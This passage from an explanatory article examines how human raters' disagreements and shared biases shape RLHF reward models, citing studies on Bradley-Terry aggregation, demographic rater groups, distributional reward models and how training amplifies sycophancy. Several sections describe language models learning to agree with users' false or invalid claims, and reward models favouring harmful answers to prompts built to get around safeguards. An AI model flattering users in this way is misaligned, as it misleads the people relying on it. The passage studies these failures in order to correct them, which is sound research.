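
| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

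B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores imply that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Without C in the data, A would have received the highest reward. The reward therefore depends partly on which other responses the developer chose to include.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain influence by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. To do this on purpose, they would have to guess how others vote, and most paid raters have little reason to try.

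Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are from high-income families who would rather not see information about a grant for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from the information and 20% gain 20 points. Including it would raise the average benefit by 3.2 points, but 80% of the labels would favor leaving it out. They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The reward model does rank responses by average benefit if hidden influences add the same kind of random noise to every response. Raters' ordinary mistakes therefore distort the ranking less than lasting differences in how much people care.

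The Borda result assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often. Many real datasets have only two responses per prompt, and the reward model has to generalise from one prompt to another, so its scores will follow the Borda rule only roughly.

### A shared bias looks like quality

If all raters favour some feature of a response, the Bradley-Terry gap becomes

reward gap = difference in quality + difference in bias

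Suppose a user states something false. One response corrects the error and is 1 point better than another that agrees with the user, but raters add 1.5 points to the second response for agreeing. They choose the agreeing response 62% of the time, and a reward model trained on their choices scores it 0.5 points higher. Testing the model on new labels from the same raters won't reveal the problem, because a model that has learned the bias predicts those labels better than one that judges quality correctly.

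A bias that differs between raters does less damage than one they share. If half the raters add 1 point to the correction and half subtract 1 point, the two groups choose it 88% and 50% of the time, respectively. The pooled gap is then 0.80, which is too small but still favours the better response. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same reasoning to strain. Shifts that scatter around a stable preference act like noise, whereas a persistent shift in one direction remains after pooling, even if the raters work independently.

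### Do raters reward agreement with the user?

A model that tells users what they want to hear is called sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses by 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, and used a regression to predict the raters' choices from them. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no single feature shifted that probability by more than about six percentage points.

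Agreeing with users is often right, however, because many of their claims are true. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. They used Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness (HH-RLHF), Community Alignment, and data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on responses. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

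| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters favoured agreeable responses most clearly when the user's moral claim was invalid. That result is imprecise, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and 100 comparisons would give a margin of error of about 15 points.

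The overall gaps look small partly because the two responses were often equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, raters chose it 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Unlike the regression by Sharma and colleagues, these figures do not control for other qualities of the responses.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when a developer trains a language model against a biased reward. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

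new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of training. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 30% of its responses before training, and every agreeing response has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. Agreement rises to 41% with a β of 1, 54% with a β of 2, and 76% with a β of 4. If the model never agrees with the claim before training, agreement stays at zero.

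When rewards vary within each kind of response, agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(β × reward) is higher for agreeing responses than for corrections. Only the average reward of each kind matters under weak training, but a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can be enough to increase agreement when training is strong.

According to Shapira and colleagues, whether the reward favours agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response over the correction. The reward can therefore favour correction even when a majority of raters choose the agreeing response in most pairs. For example, if 55% of raters choose the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do so in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11 and the reward favours correction.

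To see how common such rewards are, the researchers took prompts in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward for 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

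This experiment supports the account of amplification, but it doesn't show that raters caused the rewards for agreement. A reward model that can't identify the right answer may score the better-written response higher.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, since someone with a misconception will tend to prefer the response that shares it. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this idea, but the datasets differ in many other ways. A direct test would have the prompt's writer and an independent rater judge the same responses.

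Replacing human raters with language models may not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately selected values likely to make a model agree inappropriately, such as supportiveness. They trained a small model on the judgments of a language model whose grading criteria emphasised these values. The small model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with criteria that played the values down.

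### Training on different groups of raters

Ali and colleagues trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the 1,095 participants' ratings. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers.

Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 5.0 percentage points, and training on white instead of Black participants' ratings raised them by 4.7. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.4 points. The groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings, so the amount of data does not explain the differences.

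The statistical tests treat the seven models as independent evidence, but all seven learned from the same participants, only 138 of whom were Black. The results therefore show that the differences recur across models, but not that they would recur with new raters. Splitting one group at random and training a model on each half would show how much models differ by chance.

The scores also reflect only GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how emotionally aware each model was. Black participants might have judged the model trained on their own ratings to be better.

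### Do the training methods use equal data?

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each lowered toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the estimated number of ratings available to each method, based on 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses and a reported disagreement rate of about 85%.

| Method | Change in toxicity | Ratings available |
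|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| Pick one rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 | about 260 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The comparison between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is weak evidence for this, because keeping every rating gave about three times as many ratings. Unanimous items did worst, but they were also by far the fewest.

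Averaging gives better support, since it used one value per response, like the majority vote, but performed nearly as well as keeping every rating. The majority vote probably did poorly because three people often choose three different points on a five-point scale. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, which makes the method similar to picking one rating. An average keeps more of the information in the three ratings.

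The comparison of rating scales has a similar flaw. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a two-point scale. But the two-point version left out all neutral ratings, so it had less data. The researchers also derived the shorter scales from the original five-point answers, so the experiment measures the effect of discarding detail rather than the effect of asking a simpler question.

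### Whose opinions reward models match

A developer can also test a finished reward model on survey questions. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven public reward models score every possible answer to questions from U.S. opinion surveys and from PRISM, then converted the scores into percentages. If two answers score 0 and 1, for example, they receive 27% and 73%. Yang then compared these percentages with people's answers on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

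The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of demographic group. For all PRISM participants together, the match ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the model. But the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the U.S. questions. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

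A reward model can match a group's opinions poorly even if its raters shared those opinions. It usually starts as a language model that has absorbed opinions from its training text. The responses that raters compared also limit what they could teach it, because labels on recipes and computer code contain little information about the raters' views on abortion or taxes.

The conversion method may matter too. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by five would leave its ranking of answers unchanged but turn the 27% and 73% into 1% and 99%. A model with closely spaced scores will therefore tend to match groups whose members are evenly divided, whatever its raters thought. A developer would have to train the same base model on the same responses with labels from different groups, and compare each version with the base model, to isolate the raters' influence.

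### Reward models on items that divide people

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared the average human judgments with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores correlated substantially less with the human averages on items where raters disagreed most and on responses of similar quality.

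Some of this drop would occur even if the reward models were equally accurate everywhere. If a model's errors are as large as the differences in quality between responses, its scores correlate with quality at 0.71. If the responses differ half as much, the same errors lower the correlation to 0.45. Average ratings are also less precise where raters disagree. Correlating the average ratings from two random halves of the 25 raters would show how high a correlation is possible on those items.

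Several responses can also be good at once. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support. Picking a single winner would discard the other acceptable responses, even where they reflect a different but reasonable view. For instance, Malaysia's independence can refer to Malaya's independence in 1957 or to the formation of the wider federation in 1963.

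Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more accepted responses, so cultural differences are not needed to explain the 79%. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. An ordinary reward model can give two responses the same score, so the loss they describe comes mainly from keeping only the winning response.

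### What each remedy assumes

The main remedies suit different causes of disagreement.

| Remedy | Source of disagreement it assumes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out inconsistent raters | Wavering or carelessness | Repeated labels |
| Rater-specific model | Lasting differences between individuals | Rater identities and many labels per person |
| Group-weighted model | Lasting differences between known groups | Accurate group membership |
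| Distributional model | Any hidden difference | Comparisons only |

A rater-specific model predicts each person's judgments separately. It would capture the split between raters in the 60–40 example, and Ali and colleagues note that such models can recover minority views that a majority vote loses. With few labels per person, however, it may treat a rater's inconsistent answers as a stable preference. It will also learn a rater's habit of choosing the left response as accurately as a real preference, unless the developer corrects for position.

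Group-weighted models give some groups more influence or, as in MaxMin-RLHF, are trained for the group they serve worst. They help when groups want different things, but most disagreement in the toxicity datasets was between members of the same group, which weighting groups does not address.

Siththaranjan and colleagues built distributional models, which predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested one version, which estimates a mean and a spread, on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model's training data did not show which standard each label followed. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure evidently reflects the different standards behind the labels.

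Using the spread can also make a chatbot more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A second distributional version, which judged each response by the low end of its range, did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

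Siththaranjan and colleagues count both noisy decisions and different values as hidden context, so a wide spread could come from either. Their models also cannot separate the two pools in the 60–40 example without rater identities. Avoiding responses with a wide spread makes sense if some raters consider them dangerous, but it would also penalise a joke that half of the raters love.

None of these models corrects a bias that all raters share. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false claim. The penalty would be just large enough to keep training from increasing such agreement. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 would hold agreement at 30%. They have not tested this in training, and the developer would need a reliable way to recognise both agreement and false claims. If the penalty also applied to agreement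 with true claims, the model would learn to contradict users who are right.
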